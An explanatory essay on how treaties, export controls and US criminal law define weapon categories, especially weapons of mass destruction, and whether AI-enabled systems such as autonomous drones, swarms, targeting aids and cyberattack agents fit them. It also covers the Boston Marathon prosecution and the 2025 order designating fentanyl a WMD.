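# Whether Advanced AI Weapons Can Be Fitted into Legal Weapon Categories

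## What a legal weapon category is and what it must do

A legal weapon category is a class of weapons that a treaty, export regulation or criminal statute defines so that the same rule applies to every weapon in it. Anti-personnel mines, chemical weapons, battle tanks and machine guns are examples. The broadest division is between weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and conventional weapons, which are all other weapons. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined WMD as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

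Governments defined most of these categories by a weapon's hardware, including its materials, its size and what it does on impact. Some weapons now also depend on software. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both field drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, but that a battlefield of fully autonomous drones has not yet arrived. An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs one, in which machine learning or similar software helps to find, choose or strike targets. It may fall inside an existing category more or less by accident, or outside all of them.

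### Why states sort weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has rules that apply to every weapon. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the main ones: no weapon may cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or be used indiscriminately or disproportionately. Applying these rules takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to weigh military gain against civilian harm in each attack. A legal weapon category settles some of these questions in advance. If a country has banned anti-personnel mines, for example, its soldiers do not have to judge whether laying a particular mine would be proportionate.

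How precise a category's definition needs to be depends on the consequences of falling into the category. An outright ban covers production, transfer and stockpiling as well as use, so it applies to factories and depots in peacetime. Its definition has to settle what a state must destroy and what its civilian industry may keep, even for substances such as chlorine, which disinfects drinking water but can also kill people.

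A treaty that caps numbers needs even more precise wording, because the parties have to agree on what they are counting. The 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, has an annex of 124 defined terms, as Jean Pascal Zanders points out in The Trench's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty are looser. Both restrict where states may place WMD, but neither defines the term precisely, as Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, observes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Treaties that provide for more verification tend to have more elaborate definitions, as Zanders argues. His further claim that treaties without verification do not define their weapons at all is too strong, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet its first article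 uses purpose to identify what it bans.

Rules on use can leave more open than export rules. The commander who applies a rule on use knows the target, the place and roughly who lives nearby, and can use that knowledge to fill the gaps. An export official knows none of this and works from a specification sheet, often before anyone has fired the weapon. Export rules therefore rely on lists and numbers. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which makes its parties assess arms exports before they approve them, builds on the categories of the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists these as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers, with small arms and light weapons as an additional category. Weapons that fit no entry are not controlled. Control Arms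 (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, complains that grenades and mortars under 75 mm have been outside the treaty from the beginning.

Criminal law needs the most exact wording, because a prison term depends on it. Under US federal law, carrying a gun in a violent or drug-trafficking crime adds at least five years to the sentence. If the gun is a machine gun, the minimum is thirty years, and a jury has to find beyond reasonable doubt that it was one.

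### Weapons, means and methods, and the weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to new weapons whatever their category. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In this check, called a weapon review, the reviewer can reject the weapon or attach conditions, for example that the armed forces use it only in defence.

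The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) derives their meanings from treaties, state practice and scholarship. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Some states, including France and Germany, also count operations that stop a computer network from working as attacks. The term "weapon" also covers weapon systems, which are weapons together with their integral sensors and software. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors, as a single weapon system because it links detection to engagement in one continuous process. Means of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Methods are ways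 of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing.

These distinctions determine what gets reviewed. The United States is not a party to the Protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and that policy covers only weapons and weapon systems. Software that counts as a means of warfare but not as a weapon or weapon system could therefore escape review in the United States, while a party to the Protocol would have to review it.

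The review is an unreliable safeguard. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries have a known practice of reviewing new weapons. Some states outside the Protocol also have review procedures, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Each state judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law, and most reviews stay secret, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either finding out.

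Software adds a further difficulty because it changes after approval. Buchan treats a materially changed weapon as a new one. If programmers modify a tool that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues intruders into theirs, the state must review it again. The state need not repeat the review of an AI-enabled drone if engineers reduce its weight to save fuel. Nearly every update that a military AI system would receive falls between these two cases, and whether it requires a new review depends on the facts.

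### What a definition can turn on

Zanders divides treaty definitions into broad ones, which depend on the purpose a technology might be used for, and technical ones, which describe features such as size or payload. AI-enabled weapons require a finer division into seven properties.

Materials or technology are the most tangible basis for a category. A bomb that works by nuclear fission is a nuclear weapon, whatever its size. Other categories use a measurable threshold, which anyone can apply with a balance or a ruler. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, and the 75 mm line for mortars is another such threshold.

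Effects are what the weapon does to people or things. They are usually the reason anyone wanted a rule, but they depend heavily on where, how and in what quantity someone uses the weapon. Design purpose is what the maker built the weapon to do, and use is what the holder does with it. These can differ. For example, some smoke munitions give off poisonous fumes, but The Trench explains that they would not count as chemical weapons unless someone set out to create a toxic cloud.

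The remaining two properties are capability and autonomy. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Government experts in Geneva agreed on wording for lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026 that relies on capability. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the word "capable" could cover parts of sensor networks that are not weapons. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person, especially in the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Both properties may be invisible from the outside, and a software update can change both.

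### Five standards for a definition

A definition that has to support a treaty or an export control should meet five standards:

1. It catches the weapons that gave rise to the rule.
2. It leaves out everything else, including civilian goods and weapons that states have no intention of giving up.
3. Officials can apply it before anyone uses the weapon.
4. Other states, inspectors or courts can check the result.
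5. It survives technical change.

Meeting one of these requirements often makes it harder to meet another. Numerical and mechanical definitions are easy to apply and check, but engineers can design around them. US law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock, an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire at close to machine-gun speed, did not meet this definition. Lists also become outdated. Control Arms notes that states have not updated the scope of the Arms Trade Treaty since they adopted it, and that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may fall outside it, depending on how each government reads the text.

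Purpose-based definitions age better. A poison invented next year is a chemical weapon if a state holds it for hostile ends, without any amendment. These definitions do worse on the fourth standard, checking, because nobody can see a purpose, and inspectors who want evidence of one have to enter civilian plants. Effects-based definitions have trouble with the third standard, because an official who must decide today cannot wait for the casualty figures and has to predict them. Autonomy is also hard to check, because full autonomy exists mainly in code, as Kallenborn notes in his article for the Modern War Institute.

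How much each failure matters depends on what the category is used for. An export rule is useless if officials cannot apply it in advance, but a rule on battlefield conduct can still work with that defect. A category that is hard to check might be tolerable in a declaration of principle, but it would make a treaty almost unworkable between rivals who each suspect the other of cheating.

### Seven example systems

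Seven systems, some in service and some not, cover most of the ground over which states and scholars argue.

The Phalanx is a ship's automatic defence gun, a radar-guided 20 mm weapon that the US Navy first installed in 1980. According to the US Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, tracks and fires at anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute against these targets.

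The radar-hunting loitering munition is the Harpy, an expendable armed drone made by the Israeli company IAI. Its crew can launch it without knowing where the target is, and it then searches an area for enemy radars and attacks the one it finds. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), describes it as "fully autonomous".

The cheap quadcopter is a small attack drone that a pilot flies through a video link. The pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone flies to it even if jamming then cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts the price of one maker's AI vision module at roughly $70. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around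 70 to 80 percent. A person still picks the target, whereas New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a Ukrainian test in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

The hypothetical swarm consists of 1,000 small drones, each carrying a charge large enough to kill a person. The drones share information and divide the targets among themselves, without a person approving each strike. The number is realistic, since Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, although fighting together is much harder than flying together. Armies are working on coordinated attacks. The US Army held a live-fire demonstration of coordinated drone strikes in Germany (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*), and Chinese state television showed a full demonstration of the Atlas swarm system in March 2026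 (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

The targeting decision-support system sifts intelligence data and recommends targets to people, who decide. It has no warhead. Buchan describes two such systems that Israel has used in its war with Hamas: Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures. In both cases, analysts vet the output and intelligence officers make the final choice.

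An AI agent that carries out cyberattacks receives a goal, such as shutting down an enemy's fuel depots, then works out how to get into the networks and chooses what to disable, without an operator directing each step. Buchan cites Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that struck Iranian facilities, as an early example of software that selects its own targets, though Stuxnet followed instructions its developers had written beforehand.

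Unlike the other systems, the general-purpose AI model was not built as a weapon. The same model can draft a letter, write a program or summarise an intelligence report. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with access can copy as a file. A developer could build the decision-support system or the cyberattack agent on top of such a model without changing its weights.

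## How weapons of mass destruction were defined

The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction was an early attempt to put weapons that did not yet exist into a legal category. Diplomats wrote it to divide work between two UN committees, which explains most of its oddities.

### A boundary between two commissions

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in a Christmas address in 1937, when the new weapon people feared most was the bomber. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, traces its use in diplomacy to November 1945, when US President Harry Truman met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. The three leaders wanted states to give up atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used nearly the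 same words in its first resolution, which created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how states could give up these weapons.

The phrase "adaptable to mass destruction" is loose enough to cover a fleet of ordinary bombers. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers carrying incendiaries burned down much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people. Nobody had to decide in 1946 whether such bombers counted, because the phrase only described an aspiration.

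Defining weapons of mass destruction became a practical problem in February 1947, when the Security Council set up a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, and excluded from its work all matters that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. Those matters included weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", so the new Commission's scope was unclear until it was decided which weapons fit that description.

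According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, Franklin Lindsay, an adviser to the US delegation, proposed covering any "instrument or invention" that could kill people and wreck buildings as badly as an epidemic or a natural disaster, naming plague, famine, floods and earthquakes. This definition would have aged well because it depended only on what a weapon could do, with no list of weapons and no mention of physics or chemistry. But it would have been nearly useless to the Commission. Some floods drown nobody and others have killed hundreds of thousands, so the comparison does not set a clear threshold. A bomber fleet can also do as much damage as a bad earthquake, so the definition might have classed many of the conventional armaments the Commission was there to discuss as weapons of mass destruction.

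The Commission did not adopt Lindsay's wording. On 12 August 1948 it passed a resolution advising the Security Council that the Commission's jurisdiction covered all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It defined weapons of mass destruction mostly by listing them. The Soviet Union voted against the resolution because it wanted to deal with atomic and conventional disarmament together. Both commissions were deadlocked by 1950, and in 1952 the UN replaced them with a single Disarmament Commission, which did not need to separate the two subjects, though the definition remained in use.

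### Four kinds of weapon and an open clause

The closed part of the definition lists four kinds of weapon, identified by how they work: "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". An official can apply this part without estimating casualties, because a shell filled with nerve agent is a chemical weapon whether it lands in a city or in an empty field. The list has also remained usable through considerable technical change. The hydrogen bomb and the nerve agent VX both came after 1948, and states treated them as nuclear and chemical weapons without arguing about their effects.

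The word "lethal" in the list excludes chemicals that only incapacitate, and the grammar leaves unclear whether it also applies to biological weapons. If it does, a disease meant to kill cattle or wheat might not be covered. The list also includes radioactive material weapons, which scatter radioactive matter without a nuclear explosion, even though they would probably cause few immediate deaths and do most of their harm by contaminating ground that people then have to abandon.

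The open part of the definition adds "any weapons developed in the future" with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb or other weapons ...". Most of this wording is open to interpretation.

The phrase "developed in the future" excludes the incendiaries that burned Tokyo, however many people they killed, because they already existed in 1948. The exclusion makes sense for a body that wanted to keep bombers on its own agenda, but it means the clause would treat a new weapon more strictly than an old one with the same effect.

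The word "characteristics" suggests that the test concerns what a weapon is built to do, so a weapon can be classified before it is used. But the text does not define what counts as one weapon. One atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, whereas the Tokyo raid took hundreds of aircraft and a very large number of small bombs. The drafters had no reason to consider whether a thousand small munitions launched together count as one weapon or a thousand.

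"Destructive effect" is also awkward, because a chemical weapon can kill everyone in a building and leave the building standing. Damage to property presumably counts as a destructive effect if the atomic bomb is the model, but it cannot be required for a weapon to qualify if the model is nerve gas.

The largest gap is in the benchmark. "Comparable" comes with no number of deaths and no area, and the clause offers a choice between the atomic bomb and the other listed weapons. These are very far apart. In *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, estimated what a single missile might do to an unprotected city under the same moderate weather conditions:

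| Warhead | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 300 kg of sarin, a nerve agent | 60 to 200 |
| 30 kg of anthrax spores | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| Nuclear, 12.5 kilotons (about the Hiroshima bomb) | 23,000 to 80,000 |

On these figures, the nuclear warhead kills about 400 times as many people as the sarin missile. Other assumptions about wind, crowding or shelter would change all the numbers, but plausible ones seem unlikely to close the gap. A future weapon that could kill 500 people in one attack is therefore clearly "comparable" to the sarin missile but far less destructive than the atomic bomb. Because the definition joins the two benchmarks with "or", read literally it requires a weapon to match only the lower one. That reading would include a lot of what armies now regard as ordinary firepower, provided it was new enough.

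The definition also does not specify who decides whether a weapon meets it. This did little harm while the definition was used only to divide work between committees, because a dispute over a borderline weapon would have been about which committee should handle it. Under a treaty ban with the same wording, each government would decide whether its own new weapons were covered.

### The term in treaties

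Negotiators put the term "weapons of mass destruction" into treaties without defining it. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place in orbit objects carrying "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", or to station such weapons in space in any other way. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 similarly bans these weapons from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, along with launchers and storage sites built for them. Neither ban covers conventional weapons, so whether a particular weapon is prohibited could depend on the missing definition.

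In the Senate hearings on the Outer Space Treaty, American officials said they understood "weapons of mass destruction" to include chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons capable of mass destruction like that caused by nuclear weapons. This resembles the 1948 text, but it compares future weapons only with nuclear weapons, the higher of that text's two benchmarks. Another party could use the lower benchmark, and its reading would fit the treaty's wording equally well.

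In practice the vagueness has caused few problems. Both superpowers were worried about nuclear weapons, which the treaties cover by name, and neither had much reason to keep nerve gas or anthrax in orbit or on the seabed. Because states were giving up an option that few of them wanted, they could accept imprecision that they would not have accepted in a treaty about weapons they already owned.

States still disagree over the space rule. In 2024, after the United States had accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. Russia had argued that it should cover all weapons in space. Later that year the General Assembly adopted its own resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space by 167 votes to 4, with Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria against, according to a United Nations press release. The dispute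 was partly over whether the ban should be limited to weapons of mass destruction. The meaning of the term was hardly an issue, because a nuclear weapon is a weapon of mass destruction under any definition.

When states wanted to abolish weapons they already held, they named those weapons. The two most successful bans on weapons of mass destruction, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, therefore do not depend on how that term is defined. Both mention it in their preambles, where it has no operative effect. Their operative articles cover biological agents, toxins and toxic chemicals, and distinguish forbidden holdings from permitted ones by purpose. Neither convention requires proof of mass effect. A single vial of a pathogen held for hostile use violates the biological convention, and the chemical convention covers substances that cause only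 temporary incapacitation, which the 1948 definition had excluded by using the word "lethal".

### The dispute over new types

In 1975 the Soviet Union tried to turn the open clause into a treaty. It asked the General Assembly to consider a ban on developing and manufacturing "new types" of weapons of mass destruction and "new systems" of such weapons, and submitted a draft. The draft did not identify the weapons; the parties were to specify them in further negotiations. Western governments replied that they could not sign a treaty without knowing what it covered.

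The Soviet Union produced a fuller definition in 1977. It defined new types of weapons of mass destruction as those based on scientific principles that nobody had yet discovered or used for mass destruction, with effects equal to or greater than those of known types. Its examples were radiological weapons, beams of charged or neutral particles, infrasound, and electromagnetic radiation aimed at living things.

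The examples helped the Western case more than the Soviet one. Radiological weapons had been on the 1948 list for almost thirty years, so they were not a new type, and nobody had shown that infrasound or particle beams could kill on the required scale. The United States, Britain and their allies argued that each new weapon needed its own agreement, negotiated once governments could describe the weapon and work out how to check compliance. A general ban, they said, would give inspectors nothing to look for and could cast suspicion on ordinary physics and biology.

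Cold War interests also played a part on both sides. "New systems" might have included a new missile or submarine for existing nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union was also campaigning against the American neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill more with radiation than with blast, and in 1978 it proposed a separate convention against that weapon. The United States regarded the neutron bomb as a nuclear weapon like any other, to be dealt with, if at all, in nuclear arms talks. In 1977 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions under the same title, one along Soviet lines and the other affirming the 1948 definition and favouring separate agreements.

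The Western approach succeeded with a 1977 convention that prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, such as deliberately causing earthquakes or tidal waves, where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what they meant by these words. "Widespread", for instance, meant an area of several hundred square kilometres. Diplomats could therefore quantify an effect when they were dealing with a particular danger. Agreement was probably also easier because no state had a working earthquake weapon to give up.

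Radiological weapons were the main test of the case-by-case method, and the method failed. The United States suggested a ban in 1976, and in 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted joint proposals for a treaty to the negotiating body in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament. They defined a radiological weapon as a device, other than a nuclear explosive, specifically designed to spread radioactive material so that its radiation causes harm. This definition is quite clear because it is based on what the device was designed to do. It excludes reactors and radioactive sources used in hospitals, as well as nuclear bombs, even though their fallout also spreads harmful radioactive material.

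Several non-aligned states objected to the treaty's exclusion of nuclear explosives, which they thought might lend those weapons some legitimacy. Sweden wanted the treaty to forbid attacks on nuclear power stations as well, arguing that bombing a reactor was a far more likely way to spread radiation than using a purpose-built weapon. Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made that argument harder to dismiss. The superpowers would not accept the addition, and the talks faded out in the early 1990s without a treaty. Radiological weapons still have no convention of their own, even though they have been on the list of weapons of mass destruction since 1948, no major power was keen to own them, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a definition.

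The 1975 initiative survives as a General Assembly resolution, now sponsored by Belarus, that comes back every three years. It refers to the 1948 definition and requests that the Conference on Disarmament keep the matter under review and, when necessary, recommend negotiations on "identified types" of new weapons. The phrase "identified types" concedes the main Western point, but the United States still voted against the resolution in 2005 and in later rounds. In the most recent vote, held on 2 November 2026 in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, 177 states voted in favour, according to the Belarusian broadcaster ОНТ's *В ООН приняли белорусскую резолюцию о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026). China, Russia and Pakistan were among the co-sponsors. In SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, the Belarusian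 foreign ministry presents the total as proof of the initiative's relevance, but it may equally reflect that the resolution requires little of the states that vote for it.

No weapon has entered the category through the open clause. The Conference on Disarmament has not recommended negotiations on any new type, and it works by consensus, so a single state that owns or wants a weapon can block a recommendation to negotiate on it. Other weapons have since been called weapons of mass destruction under different definitions, for example the much wider one in US criminal law.

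### The seven systems under the 1948 text

None of the seven example systems is on the closed list. A quadcopter carrying a canister of nerve agent would be, because of the nerve agent and regardless of the quadcopter's software.

Only the open clause could still cover these weapons. The Phalanx gun, the Harpy and the quadcopter are all newer than 1948, but each destroys one missile, radar or vehicle at a time, which is not comparable to either benchmark. The swarm is harder to classify because the answer depends on which benchmark is used and whether a thousand drones count as one weapon.

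The software systems also fit badly because their destructive effects come largely from other things. A decision-support system has no destructive effect apart from the bombs that officers drop on its advice, and those bombs are conventional. It could help an army strike many more targets in a day, but the 1948 text compares weapons and does not cover how quickly they are used. The cyberattack agent might cause a brief power cut, or a catastrophe if it opened the gates of a large dam. Its destructive effect depends largely on what it attacks, so it has no stable characteristic to compare with a bomb's. If the general-purpose model helped someone make a pathogen, only the pathogen would be on the list.

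Lindsay's wording would have treated these last two differently. An "instrument or invention" need not be a weapon, and a program that can flood a valley can cause destruction on the scale of a flood. The same wording would also cover the dam's own control software and many other useful inventions.

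## How the term weapons of mass destruction was widened

Diplomats have not changed the 1948 definition, but governments have written many others for their own use. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, a survey first published in 2006 for the US National Defense University, found more than 40 official or semi-official definitions. One of the widest, in American criminal law, covers a single hand grenade. In December 2025, President Donald Trump applied the term "weapon of mass destruction" to a street drug.

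### Five meanings of one term

Most of the definitions that Carus collected are variations of five:

- **NBC:** nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
- **CBRN:** the same weapons plus radiological ones.
- **CBRNE:** CBRN weapons plus high explosives.
- **Mass casualty:** any weapon that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers of people, whatever it is made of.
- **Mass effect:** any means of causing destruction or disruption on a massive scale, which can include a cyberattack.

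The NBC, CBRN and CBRNE definitions are lists, so an official can apply them by finding out what is inside a device. The mass-casualty and mass-effect definitions depend on a weapon's consequences. The 1948 text uses both approaches. It lists the known CBRN weapons and covers future weapons by comparing their effects.

The choice of definition changes the answer for quite ordinary cases:

| Device | NBC | CBRN | CBRNE | Mass casualty | Mass effect |
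|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Dirty bomb" that kills nobody but closes a city centre | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One hand grenade | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattack that cuts a country's power for a week | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes |

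No device in the table gets the same answer in every column. American officials also disagreed about which definition to use. Carus found that the US Defense Department had adopted "fundamentally inconsistent" definitions, some of which differed from the one in White House strategy documents. In 2001 the department's official dictionary still allowed high explosives to count as weapons of mass destruction. Later editions restricted the term to CBRN weapons capable of a high order of destruction or of causing mass casualties, which would exclude the Oklahoma City bomb. The choice of definition has practical consequences because the department has to assign units and budgets.

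### Any destructive device

The American offence of using a weapon of mass destruction is in section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Congress created it in 1994, about eighteen months after a truck bomb killed six people at the World Trade Center.

In a typical case, a prosecutor must prove three things. First, the defendant used a weapon of mass destruction, or threatened, attempted or conspired to use one, without lawful authority. Second, the attack had a link to the United States. An American victim abroad is enough, and so is a target inside the country if the attack affected interstate commerce. Third, the device met the section's definition of a weapon of mass destruction.

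Much of that definition resembles the 1948 list. It covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. But it also covers "any destructive device", a term that Congress borrowed from section 921, part of federal firearms law. The Ninth Circuit's *Firearms—Unlawful Transportation of Destructive Device*, a model instruction for juries, reproduces the wording. Destructive devices include:

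- explosive, incendiary or poison gas bombs, grenades and mines
- rockets with more than four ounces (113 grams) of propellant
- missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce (7 grams) of explosive
- guns with a bore of more than half an inch (12.7 mm), apart from some sporting shotguns
- parts for making any of these

This definition does not require mass destruction, or even one death. The US Army's standard hand grenade holds about 26 times the explosive threshold for a missile.

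A quadcopter carrying one grenade therefore qualifies, because the grenade qualifies on its own. It makes no difference whether a pilot or an algorithm steers the quadcopter. In November 2024, prosecutors used the section to charge a man in Nashville with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, alleging that he planned to fly a drone loaded with explosives into an electricity substation.

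The Harpy meets the definition because it has an explosive warhead, and the Phalanx meets it because its 20 mm barrels are wider than half an inch. However, a navy firing a Phalanx under orders has lawful authority. Each drone in the swarm would meet the definition on its own, so a court would not have to decide whether a thousand drones are one weapon. The decision-support system, the cyberattack agent and the general-purpose model all fall outside the definition. If the cyberattack agent opened a dam and the flood killed people in a town, prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those on computer crime and murder.

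### The Boston Marathon case

On 15 April 2013 Dzhokhar and Tamerlan Tsarnaev set off two homemade pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding hundreds. Tamerlan died during the manhunt, and the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* charged Dzhokhar with use of a weapon of mass destruction and malicious destruction of property resulting in death. That June the Justice Department (2013) brought an indictment that identified the weapon as "a destructive device" under section 921, so prosecutors did not have to show that a pressure-cooker bomb was comparable to an atomic bomb or nerve gas.

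The weapons of mass destruction charges made little difference to the punishment Tsarnaev faced. He stood trial on 30 counts, 17 of which carried the death penalty, according to PBS. Only three of the 17 were for weapons of mass destruction, one for conspiracy and one for each bomb. The *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2015) also lists convictions for bombing a place of public use and for using a firearm in a violent crime, in both cases resulting in death. Federal law counts destructive devices as firearms, so each pressure cooker bomb at the marathon was legally both a firearm and a weapon of mass destruction.

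The jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev on all 30 counts and recommended death on six, according to the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *United States v. Tsarnaev*. The ruling reinstated his death sentence, which an appeals court had thrown out, though litigation over possible juror bias continued. All six counts concerned the bomb he had planted himself. Only one was a weapons of mass destruction count, so without it the jury would still have had five on which to recommend death.

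Section 2332a matters more when an attack fails, because it allows a life sentence for an attempt that hurts nobody. The Nashville defendant also faced a charge of attempting to destroy an energy facility, which carries at most 20 years, so the weapons of mass destruction charge raised his maximum sentence to life.

### The fentanyl order

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. It is also the main cause of fatal overdoses in the United States, where synthetic opioids killed more than 70,000 people in 2023. The drug-policy magazine Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* says that by 2025 federal officials had been promoting the idea of treating fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction for at least seven years, in order to tap money set aside for countering such weapons. In 2022 a group of 18 state attorneys general asked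 President Joe Biden to adopt the idea.

Trump signed *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025) on 15 December 2025. The order describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", gives two milligrams as a lethal dose and warns that organised adversaries could use the drug in a large terrorist attack. It designates illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals, such as piperidone, as weapons of mass destruction.

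The definition depends mostly on the word "illicit", which covers fentanyl that someone makes, distributes or dispenses in breach of the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, or possesses with intent to do so. An ampoule that is a medicine when an anaesthetist uses it therefore becomes a weapon of mass destruction when a dealer sells it. The Chemical Weapons Convention can also classify the same substance in two ways, but the classification depends on whether the purpose is hostile. Under the order, an illegal sale is enough, even if the seller does not intend to harm the buyer.

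As its authority, the order cites only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. It names no statute that allows a president to add things to the category. Its working part is a set of instructions to departments:

- The Attorney General is to pursue traffickers, including through tougher sentences.
- The State and Treasury Departments are to act against the assets and banks involved.
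- The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, is to add fentanyl to its directives on chemical incidents at home.
- The Department of Homeland Security is to use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction to identify smuggling networks.
- The Secretary of War and the Attorney General are to determine whether the threat justifies military resources for law enforcement, consistent with section 282 of Title 10.

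Officials have to follow these instructions, but a president could have given most of them without the label. The order does not amend section 2332a, so a jury would still have to apply Congress's definition, which requires a weapon "designed or intended" to cause death or serious injury through toxic chemicals. Someone who pumped fentanyl into a ventilation system to kill the people inside would have met that definition even before the order, while a dealer selling pills to customers generally still would not. Dealers whose product kills already face a minimum of 20 years under drug law.

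The military provision is also narrow. Section 282 lets the armed forces help the Justice Department enforce certain laws on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, in emergencies that civilian agencies cannot handle alone. Those laws are in Title 18, but the trafficking offences that the order uses to define illicit fentanyl are in Title 21, so an ordinary smuggling case would not seem to qualify unless prosecutors charged it under the weapons laws. In any case, the armed forces can support drug enforcement under a separate statute.

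The political effect may be larger. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warns that the order could lead to militarised policing and abusive military action. *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Beck, 2025) notes that the order came during a dispute over American strikes on Venezuelan boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. But those strikes had begun in September, before the order, so they did not depend on the label. An expert told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the label might provide a "political hook for military action" but hardly seemed necessary, because presidents already claim very broad powers to use force. PolitiFact adds that most of the fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, and that the administration had falsely linked it to Venezuela.

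In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York for trial. The indictment charged him with narco-terrorism, cocaine trafficking and offences involving machine guns and destructive devices, but not with using a weapon of mass destruction. This suggests that even very forceful action against alleged traffickers did not need the new label, though it is only weak evidence about the order because the case concerned cocaine.

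### What the label adds and what it costs

Defenders of a wider category argue that the law should define it by the harm caused. Fentanyl kills more Americans every year than most governments' chemical weapons ever have, and losing a relative to a pipe bomb is as bad for a family as losing one to nerve gas. They also argue that the label brings heavier penalties and better resources.

The penalties matter for failed bombings, as the Nashville case shows. They made little difference in Boston, and the fentanyl order could not create penalties. Congress could have set the same sentences for bombings without mentioning mass destruction. The fentanyl order brings no new money, because it applies only within available appropriations. It may well give investigators better intelligence on smuggling, though a president could share that intelligence without calling the drug a weapon.

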